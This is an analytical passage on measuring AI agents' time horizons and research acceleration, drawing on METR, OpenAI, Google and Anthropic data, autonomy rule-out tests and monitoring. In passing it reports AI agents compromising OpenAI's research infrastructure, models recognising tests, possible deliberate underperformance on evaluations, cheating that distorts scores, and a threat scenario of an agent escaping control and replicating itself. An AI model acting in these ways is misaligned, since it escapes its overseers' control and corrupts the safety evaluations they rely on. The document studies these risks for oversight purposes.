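Most of the known errors make METR's estimate of the cost of human progress too low. One contributor said he had also spent about 500 hours in a year thinking about ideas and discussing them. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours per record, more than the average of 23 hours for the six records in the interviews. METR's figure leaves out those hours and the work behind the research papers that inspired three of the six records. METR also ignored the $3,000 to $4,000 that each of the two contributors had spent on computing, whereas experiments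 made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs.

METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models with a lower and a higher human cost. Dividing each horizon by the cost of a 1% improvement gives the speed-up at which the person catches up with the agent:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12% faster) | $160 (0.16% faster) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3% faster) | $2,300 (0.9% faster) |
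| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4% faster) | $9,400 (0.9% faster) |

Opus 4.8's horizon varies by a factor of 120, and the models rank in a different order in the top row. If human labour is cheap, people overtake the agents almost at once, before the agents have found their main improvements. If it is expensive, the agents stay ahead until they stop finding improvements, and from then on the horizon is the price of a human achieving the same 1% or so.

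Raising the human cost from $2,500 to $10,000 thus quadruples the horizon but barely changes the speed-up. Correcting the known errors would mostly raise the cost, so the true horizons are probably longer than $3,300. That would mean only that human progress is expensive, and the agents' contribution would still be about 1%. The speed-up is the safer number to quote, but the horizon in dollars is more useful to a laboratory that knows its own costs and is deciding how much to spend on agents before handing the problem to people.

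A single contest can't show how agents do on other research, so METR would like to test them on several hard problems. Few are suitable, because progress has to be steady and easy to verify, people's past progress has to be well documented, and models must not have seen the later solutions. When METR started agents from a much older record of about five minutes, it found that the agents' training data had included what people did next. A recent starting point avoids that problem but is more likely to contain other agents' work, as the 78th record did.

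The expenditure horizon also doesn't measure how well people and agents work together. A contributor who supplied the ideas and left the tuning to an agent might do far better than either alone, although METR's first trial with open-source developers showed that the combination can also be slower than the person alone. Anthropic has reported an eightfold increase in merged lines of code with Mythos, but METR points out that it is hard to infer research progress from lines of code. Measuring the combination properly would require an experiment in which some contributors worked with AI and others without it, which METR considers difficult to organise.

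## Records of real research work at OpenAI and Google

METR found few research problems on which it could compare agents with people. AI companies have far more evidence in their logs of what researchers asked agents to do and how it turned out. OpenAI published success rates from such logs in September 2026 and again on 18 November, and Google released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model between those dates. The researchers chose these tasks to get work done, so no test designer could favour clean, gradable ones.

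### How a work session becomes a data point

In September, OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines and labels each session, and sorted the tasks into bands by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and dropped data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It did not use hidden tests to determine whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

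Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can skew a success rate considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The unclear cases are probably the more open-ended ones, such as a request to work out why a result looks odd. A record of real work that omits them can therefore lean towards tasks that are easy to check, much as a benchmark does.

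People can also step in while an agent is working. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November report presents its figures as tasks that agents complete on their own. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, notes that OpenAI had also updated its method by then, so it would be a mistake to join the two reports into one series. These are the November figures from OpenAI:

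| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for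 building research infrastructure.

The agents' poor results at writing inference code are surprising, because software is the field where benchmarks show some of the longest horizons. Task length may be part of the reason, since checking on a training run probably takes a person much less time than changing a serving system. The consequences of mistakes may be another. They are minor in most of METR's tasks, according to a METR list that Witkin quotes, but a bad change to a serving system can break it for everyone who depends on it, and a badly launched training run wastes time on expensive processors.

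### A horizon from two numbers

The October rates are enough to draw a curve like METR's. What follows is arithmetic on OpenAI's published percentages, not a measured horizon. The geometric midpoints of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart, so the slope is the difference between the log-odds of success in the two bands:

$$b = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} = -0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46$$

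The log-odds of success are -0.16 at a task length of 2.8 hours and fall by 0.46 with each doubling of length. The 50% horizon is therefore about a third of a doubling (0.16 / 0.46) below 2.8 hours, at about 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is three doublings (1.39 / 0.46) below that, at about 16 minutes.

The same curve gives a 17% chance of success on a task of 24 hours, or three working days. So an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can still complete some three-day tasks, particularly with a person to redirect it. This helps to reconcile the short horizon with OpenAI's announcement in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

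The 80% horizon is sensitive to small errors in the success rates because it lies far outside the two bands. OpenAI rounds its rates to whole percentages, and rounding alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 13 to 21 minutes. If the two rates were off by three points in opposite directions, it could be under a minute or as much as 42 minutes. The same errors would move the 50% horizon only within a range of about 1.1 to 2.7 hours.

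Success rates on shorter tasks would give a much more precise estimate of the 80% horizon. OpenAI's September chart covered several bands, and Naam, working from the companies' charts, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. The exact match is partly luck, because Naam raised his figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in agents' tools, and the calculation above does not. If 10% of requests were impossible, the same two October rates would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the remaining requests. Since Naam's figure was below 16 minutes before he adjusted it, agents probably do somewhat worse on short tasks than a curve through the two long bands predicts.

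Naam finds an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google's agents. This doesn't necessarily mean that they are worse than OpenAI's, because he describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, and an adjustment can easily account for most of a difference this size. The comparison also assumes that both companies estimated human times and judged success in the same way.

### From a capability index to hours

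Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of task length at 80% success are 33 times the 16 minutes in OpenAI's internal records and 41 times the 9 minutes in Google's. This puts the estimates at about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's.

METR didn't measure either number. They come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Naam reports a rule of thumb that others had noticed: among the models METR has tested, five more points on the index go with a doubling of the 80% horizon. If a model with a score of *E*₀ has a horizon of *H*₀, a model with a score of *E* should have a horizon of about

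$$H = H_0 \times 2^{(E-E_0)/5}$$

A model that scores five points higher on the index should have twice the horizon, so growth in the index implies a doubling time for the horizon. TechRadar reports that Epoch AI has measured growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. OpenAI's internal version of the index, which uses a different mix of benchmarks, has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

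The conversion is useful because METR can't test every model, and the strongest ones exceed what its older suite could measure. The longest 80% horizon on the chart Naam uses is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with that, the gap would be 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. Naam's multiples are larger because Naam assumes that models with higher index scores have proportionally longer horizons. The assumption is reasonable, but the four-hour figure is for an Anthropic model, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not released internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam therefore has to use the index to connect Anthropic's benchmark result to everyday work at OpenAI and Google.

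Any two numbers that rise every year will seem to move together, so a good fit between the index and the horizon is weak evidence of a link. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers better evidence. Both the index and the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon showed strong signs of speeding up, apparently because of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their trend was two to three times as fast as that of other models. But the index consists of benchmark scores, so this shows that scores on some benchmarks predict the score on another. If all of these benchmarks favour work that a program can grade, a horizon predicted from the index will have the same bias.

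Naam grants that the charts may be "narrowly correct" about benchmarks, but he objects to people using them to describe real work. He cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He also says that the original *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold.

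### Why the level is so much lower

METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human would take", but for a request from inside the company, the natural comparison is a colleague who already knows the system. On a few of METR's internal jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Converting OpenAI's times to contractor times at that rate would shrink the 33-fold gap to about 2- to 7-fold.

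Naam anticipates this explanation. He notes that METR had put the difference between experts and generally skilled programmers at up to tenfold, and that the *AI 2027* forecasters had warned of a significant gap between benchmark times and real ones. He answers that the observed gaps are much larger than tenfold. They are, but insider knowledge could still explain part of them.

The standard for success probably explains some of the rest. When maintainers instead of tests judged code by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8, a factor of six. Multiplying that by the low end of the insider effect gives a factor of 30, almost the whole gap for OpenAI. This estimate is rough, since both factors come from small METR studies and may overlap. Still, it shows that two known differences, neither extreme, could produce a discrepancy about as large as the one Naam found.

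However, the classifier may be more lenient than a maintainer. According to TechRadar's summary of the November report, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier counts some of that work as successful, agents complete less than the record suggests, and judging explains less of the gap.

The gap is also larger at 80% success than at 50%. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times its 80% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 35 to 53 hours. That is 16 to 24 times the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's October figures. The gap is smaller at 50% because OpenAI's curve is flatter, with a slope of 0.46 compared with about 0.6 for METR's.

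A flat curve may result from how the data were collected. If the time estimates are often wrong, some easy jobs fall into the long bands and some hard jobs into the short ones, which brings the bands' success rates closer together. Delegation can also flatten the curve, because a researcher may give an agent almost any 20-minute chore but only the six-hour jobs that seem to suit it. Agents would then do better in the long bands than they would on a random sample of six-hour jobs, and extending the flatter curve down to 80% would make them look worse on short jobs.

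Researchers also have reason to delegate tasks that an agent will probably fail. Suppose a job takes a person six hours, an agent has a 35% chance of doing it properly, and writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes. Trying the agent first saves nearly two hours on average, even if a failed attempt is worthless. By mid-October, according to iXBT, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were sometimes running at least four agents at once, so they didn't have to wait for one attempt to finish before starting another.

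An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is a poor guide to how useful the agents are. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its headcount to keep its frontier coding agents for three months. These are opinions about hypothetical trades, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Still, it would be very strange for people to hold these opinions if the agents were good only for 16-minute jobs.

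### Is the gap growing?

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant, forecasters can add 18 months to their dates, based on METR's newest doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up for such gaps, and that even a 100-fold gap takes only seven doublings, so his more important claim is that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict.

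Google's chart covers only one period, so the evidence for a growing gap comes only from OpenAI. But OpenAI's results on tasks longer than two hours don't support the claim. With a slope of 0.6 and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, success would have risen between March and October from 23% to 49% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 32% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The actual October rates were 46% and 35%, so agents improved at long real tasks about as fast as METR's trend predicts.

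The growth of the 80% horizon depends on how one draws the curves. The first two rows below fit a separate slope to each month, and the last two use the average of the two slopes for both months:

| Calculation from the same four rates | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
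| 50% horizon, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The 80% horizon hardly grows with separate slopes, which resembles what Naam found, but it quadruples with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted METR's results better, though real work may be different. Naam's comparison also starts in June instead of March, and progress may have slowed in between. The long bands show real improvement, but they can't show whether agents became more reliable on short tasks, which is what the 80% horizon should measure.

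Some of the explanations for the level can't explain a growing gap. A constant insider advantage doesn't change the doubling time. If the advantage shrinks on longer jobs, as it did on METR's few internal jobs, the gap would narrow as horizons lengthen. A stricter standard for success also doesn't change the trend, as long as it stays equally strict and reduces every model's horizon by the same proportion.

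Impossible requests can slow the trend if they become more common. If 10% of requests are impossible, a model needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 15% are impossible, it needs 94%. With a slope of 0.6, this increase shortens the 80% horizon by 1.2 doublings, enough to cancel about four months of progress at METR's rate, which is the length of Naam's period from June to October. Researchers who launch many agents at once may well write vaguer requests than when they used one at a time. Correcting every month by the same amount would miss a rise in the share of impossible requests.

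OpenAI also tightened security during those months. After finding in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. In August it limited GPT-6 Astra to higher-security research environments. OpenAI doesn't connect these measures to the agents' success rates. But an agent that loses access to a system it needs will fail at short tasks as well as long ones, and researchers who can't use the best model everywhere will get worse results than the model's benchmark scores suggest.

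Changes in what people delegate could bias the trend either way. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If the work within each time band also got harder, the success rate would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Naam's gap would then appear to grow even if agents were improving on every task as fast as predicted from the benchmarks.

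But researchers also learn what agents are good at. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Between January and August, high-level planning remained a tiny share, while technical help and monitoring runs were among the categories that increased notably. Those two also have the highest reported success rates. If agents always succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks, and monitoring grows from a fifth of these requests to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned in November that changes in delegation may explain part of its reported gains, as Infobae notes. Some of the match between the long bands and METR's trend may therefore come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate.

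OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing success rates by both length and type of work, then calculating what October's overall rate would have been with March's mix of tasks. This would not catch changes within a category, such as researchers delegating harder kinds of monitoring. A stronger check would be to save a random sample of March's requests, along with the code and data as they were at the time, and run October's agents on them. OpenAI would have to prevent the agents from finding solutions that its staff had since added to the code. This would again be a fixed task suite, but one drawn from work that researchers had wanted done.

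## How autonomy tests inform release decisions

OpenAI's and Google's records show how useful agents are to the people who delegate work to them. Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether it could cause a disaster. The first tests for this were designed by starting with a disaster and working out which tasks a model would have to complete to cause it.

### Tasks chosen from a feared outcome

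In 2023 METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. ARC Evals worried that an agent might escape human control, obtain money, rent computers, copy itself onto them and deal with whatever went wrong. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) turned this scenario into 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a file system. Harder ones included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and carrying out a targeted phishing attack.

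The team built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude. People graded each agent's work on a task by hand as complete, partial or failed. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

Earlier tests of this kind had informed a release. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023, and OpenAI reported in the system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) that the model had been ineffective at replicating on its own. But ARC Evals hadn't tested the final version or fine-tuned the model for replication. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues warned that they couldn't rule out, based on their 12 tasks, that the next generation of models would be able to replicate on their own.

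The UK AI Security Institute later tested the component skills of replication separately. Its benchmark, RepliBench (2025), covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights, installing the copy on other computers and keeping it running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that models were improving rapidly at these skills but thought they were unlikely to replicate successfully under real-world conditions.

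Counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts makes sense for a danger that needs to happen only once. It is also lenient, since an agent that succeeds on 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Combining the skills is harder than showing them separately. If an agent has an 80% chance at each of five necessary steps and can't retry, it completes all five only 33% of the time. An agent that can notice its mistakes and try again will do much better, so evaluators can't tell from component scores alone how close a model is to completing the whole task.

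### The logic of ruling out

Evaluators learn more from these tests when a model fails than when it passes. In a rule-out test, they choose a task that is easier than the dangerous activity and that any model capable of the activity should pass. If the model fails, they conclude that it can't do the dangerous activity either. A pass doesn't prove that the model can do it, because many harmless models might also pass.

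Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time. How much they learn depends on how often models without the ability pass:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | If 10% of harmless models pass | If 90% of harmless models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After it fails | 1.4% | 11% |
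| After it passes | 70% | 21% |

When either result is plausible, a test is informative whether the model passes or fails. When nearly every model passes, as with a saturated rule-out test, evaluators learn almost nothing from the result. The developer then has to build a harder test or find another argument that the model is safe.

A model's failure on an autonomy test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it can. A poor scaffold or a small token budget can cause a failure that someone else could fix in a week, and a model could also fail deliberately. The conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability must also hold for as long as the model is in use, so evaluators want a wide margin between what the model can do and what would worry them.

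### GPT-5 and the 40-hour line

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 found the model well below METR's threshold for serious concern about three dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, AI that replicates and evades shutdown, and AI that sabotages the company developing it. The threshold was roughly a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or an 80% horizon of 8 hours on software and machine-learning work. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in any of the three ways.

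Forty hours is 17.5 times GPT-5's horizon, or about 4.1 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the best models would reach 40 hours in almost two and a half years. At the faster rate METR later measured on TH1.1, they would reach it in about a year and a half. The conclusion would have been the same if the horizon estimate had been off by a factor of two.

The inference from time horizon to danger was weaker. Nobody has observed an AI speeding up research tenfold, so METR had to judge how long a time horizon that would require. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had trained GPT-5. In its reasoning, GPT-5 sometimes identified that it was being tested, and occasionally that METR was the tester. METR found no evidence that this had invalidated its result, but deliberate failure is harder to rule out when a model can identify a test.

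By June 2026 the margin had disappeared. The 40-hour line would have been inconclusive for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's three values for that model ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR therefore drew on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-run trend to judge the model's risk. Both are reasonable evidence, but a trend only shows what a model from a given date should be able to do, so it can't catch a model that departs from the trend, which is the purpose of a rule-out test.

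### From task suites to staff surveys

Developers also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" for AI self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, relative to 2024. In the survey of OpenAI researchers reported in November, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to an arrangement much like having such an engineer's help. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of sustained progress in which each generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

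Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards for its models to their capabilities, used to have a threshold that a task suite could plausibly test, namely whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic gave its models research-engineering tasks and looked for scores low enough to rule this out. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, all of these tests were close to saturation, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. The model's system card also reported that heavy users estimated their productivity gain at a median of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times.

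Three months later, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the automated tests no longer helped to rule out the ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. If those 16 were a random sample, up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a similar survey, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also depended on internal task suites and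 on monitoring for signs of acceleration, most of it not public.

The survey figure rose to fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, read straightforwardly, this figure means the AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers an effect that large very unlikely.

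Even a true fourfold gain for staff would not make the company four times as fast, since experiments also need computing power. A simple economic model shows how the two combine:

$$\text{pace of research} \propto L^{a}\,C^{1-a}$$

*L* is effective labour, *C* is the computing power for experiments, and *a* is the weight of labour. With *C* fixed, quadrupling *L* doubles the pace if *a* is 0.5, but raises it by only 32% if *a* is 0.2. Nobody knows the value of *a* for a company like Anthropic, so a survey can't show whether research has doubled in speed, even if everyone answers accurately.

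Whether AI doubles the pace of progress matters because Anthropic's important threshold is now about pace. Rodriguez describes it as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before then, Anthropic plans to make its models much harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. The threshold determines which safeguards Anthropic should have, including for models it uses only internally.

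### Measuring the pace itself

To track the pace, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that the method places models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty, so it can estimate a model's score from whichever benchmarks the model has been tested on. Anthropic can therefore add harder tests as old ones saturate. AECI includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

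Anthropic then fits two straight lines to the scores over time, joined at a break, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If the index rose 10 points a year before the break and 20 after it, the slope ratio is 2. The ratio depends on where the break falls, on the few models after it, and on what the index contains. If Anthropic's version gives more weight than Epoch's to the skills that have improved fastest, the same models will have a higher slope ratio on Anthropic's index.

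A task suite is meant to show what one model can't do. The slope ratio used in its place shows how quickly a company's models are improving, but not what caused the change.

In September Anthropic added the R&D Automation Index, which more directly measures a possible cause of faster AI progress, the automation of AI research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the index rates each kind of work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and no work had reached AL5. But this share doesn't measure the speed of development, because the next model will arrive no sooner if the work Claude hasn't taken over still sets the schedule.

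### METR inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

They could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on agents, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. They interviewed about 15 staff members and met frequently with the two researchers who they believed knew most about measuring the acceleration. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

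METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the other evidence, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Members of the team disagreed, but most accepted the twofold estimate.

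The index result depends on the method of calculation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. Either Anthropic's older scores understate its models' abilities, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the older scores are too low, the true baseline could be higher or lower depending on which of the older models are affected, so the first explanation isn't enough to determine how to correct the 1.9.

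On METR's central figures, Anthropic's research is moving at twice its old pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Doubling the pace adds one extra year of progress per year, and AI would account for 0.8 of that year. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace, so AI raises the pace by about two thirds, which is less than a doubling.

By comparison, staff using the best internal model reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. In the simple model above, twelve times the labour raises the pace by two thirds if *a* is about 0.2, a low weight for labour. If the weight is higher, either the staff overestimated their gains or only some of them had the best model. METR considered the staff's reports very weak evidence.

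METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Outsiders can see the index result and METR's conclusion, but much of the argument connecting them is missing.

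### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic had suggested a slower pace a few months earlier. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and in September it said it saw no sustained twofold acceleration. Rodriguez says METR got a factor of 1.97 when it analysed the private numbers behind the August report.

Anthropic's phrase was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was a poor description of a number so close to the threshold, particularly one with a wide margin of error. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they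 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The September statement is harder to judge because of the word "sustained". The break in the trend was then less than a year old. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. A company will always announce a doubling late if it waits until the doubling is well established, but it will raise false alarms if it reacts to every steep stretch of a noisy graph.

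The threshold's wording is also ambiguous. If AI itself must double the pace, METR's central estimate falls short. If a doubling of the overall pace is enough, 1.9 is borderline and the confidence interval spans the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy together and thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since accepted this in a filing for its stock-market listing, citing its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and said it was evaluating the implications.

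### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Toby Ord, the philosopher who also proposed a half-life for agents, reads the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the year after. If 5 of the 19 points came from the one-off jump, the remaining 14 are 1.4 times the old yearly rate, which is Ord's figure.

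METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow steadily over several years and still reach the best model in one large step. Newer models are a better test, because a one-off jump should not repeat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, argues that a single step at Mythos could explain the scores of the public models but not those of the unreleased ones that came after it. That is a good reason to believe that something has continued to raise the pace, though it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

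The date of the break is weak evidence if AI did not cause most of the initial acceleration. Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people involved.

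Progress on measures like this has also sped up before for other reasons, such as the arrival of the reasoning models that Epoch AI studied. A new training method can raise the slope for a year or more with little help from AI agents. At Anthropic, METR has to separate that kind of progress from progress that only happened because agents ran the experiments. A researcher who tries ten of Claude's ideas and keeps one may not know whether she would have made the same progress without Claude.

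The volume of code gives another estimate. Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output in every economic model he tried, though others at METR disagree. In a model like the one above, with coding in place of labour and a weight of one half, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. If half of the new lines are padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and the output doubles. Kwa assumes that the new code is as concise and as good as the old, but the maintainers who rejected most of the AI patches in METR's study would probably disagree that it is as good.

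Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replies to Ord that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR reports that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Its judgment deserves some weight because its staff had not expected such a large acceleration and had no payment at stake. But they also write that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and an outsider can't tell whether that evidence would rule out Ord's interpretation.

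The most direct test would be to take AI away from some teams at random and see how much they slow down. Developers in METR's study were reluctant to work without AI even on individual tasks, and a company racing its competitors has much more to lose. The comparison would also miss ideas that spread from the teams with AI to those without it.

The errors could be in either direction. METR warns that the index mostly covers easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the gain in real research, and that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But index growth has at times understated the practical effect of new models, and some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended.

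### Tests arrive after use begins

A METR time-horizon run takes at least one to two weeks, and for an unreleased model METR first has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar software. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by only about 9% in two weeks, so the delay hardly affects the result. The delay matters more to a company that wants to release the model within a week, since any result that needs further investigation will arrive after the planned date.

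Internal use is a much bigger problem for tests run just before release. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. All three were still unreleased when METR published in November. At the same doubling time, the horizon grows by about 78% in three months, so a company can be using a much more capable model than the public has seen. The fear that AI will speed up AI research is about this period of internal use.

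In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform. Business Today reports that a monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 21,000 blocked actions. A company that can no longer rule out an ability depends on controls like these, and a time horizon doesn't measure whether they work.

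METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public and the estimate is sound, and it doesn't test every release, so the public can't use its graph to follow what companies have in-house. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced that METR would periodically assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. These assessments can take months. In the Anthropic project, METR's review of the risks from the models as of 15 July came out on 5 November, 113 days later, by which time the horizon of the best models would have doubled again.

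## How time horizons are turned into dates

The time horizon of the best models roughly doubled while METR was reviewing Anthropic's summer models. Forecasters want to know how many more doublings are needed before agents could run a long project without people, and how quickly those doublings will happen.

They start from a current horizon and a doubling time, then choose a target horizon that they think means autonomy. Some also allow for the gap between test tasks and real work. If growth is steady, the wait is

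$$T = D\,\log_2\frac{G\,H_{\text{target}}}{H_{\text{now}}}$$

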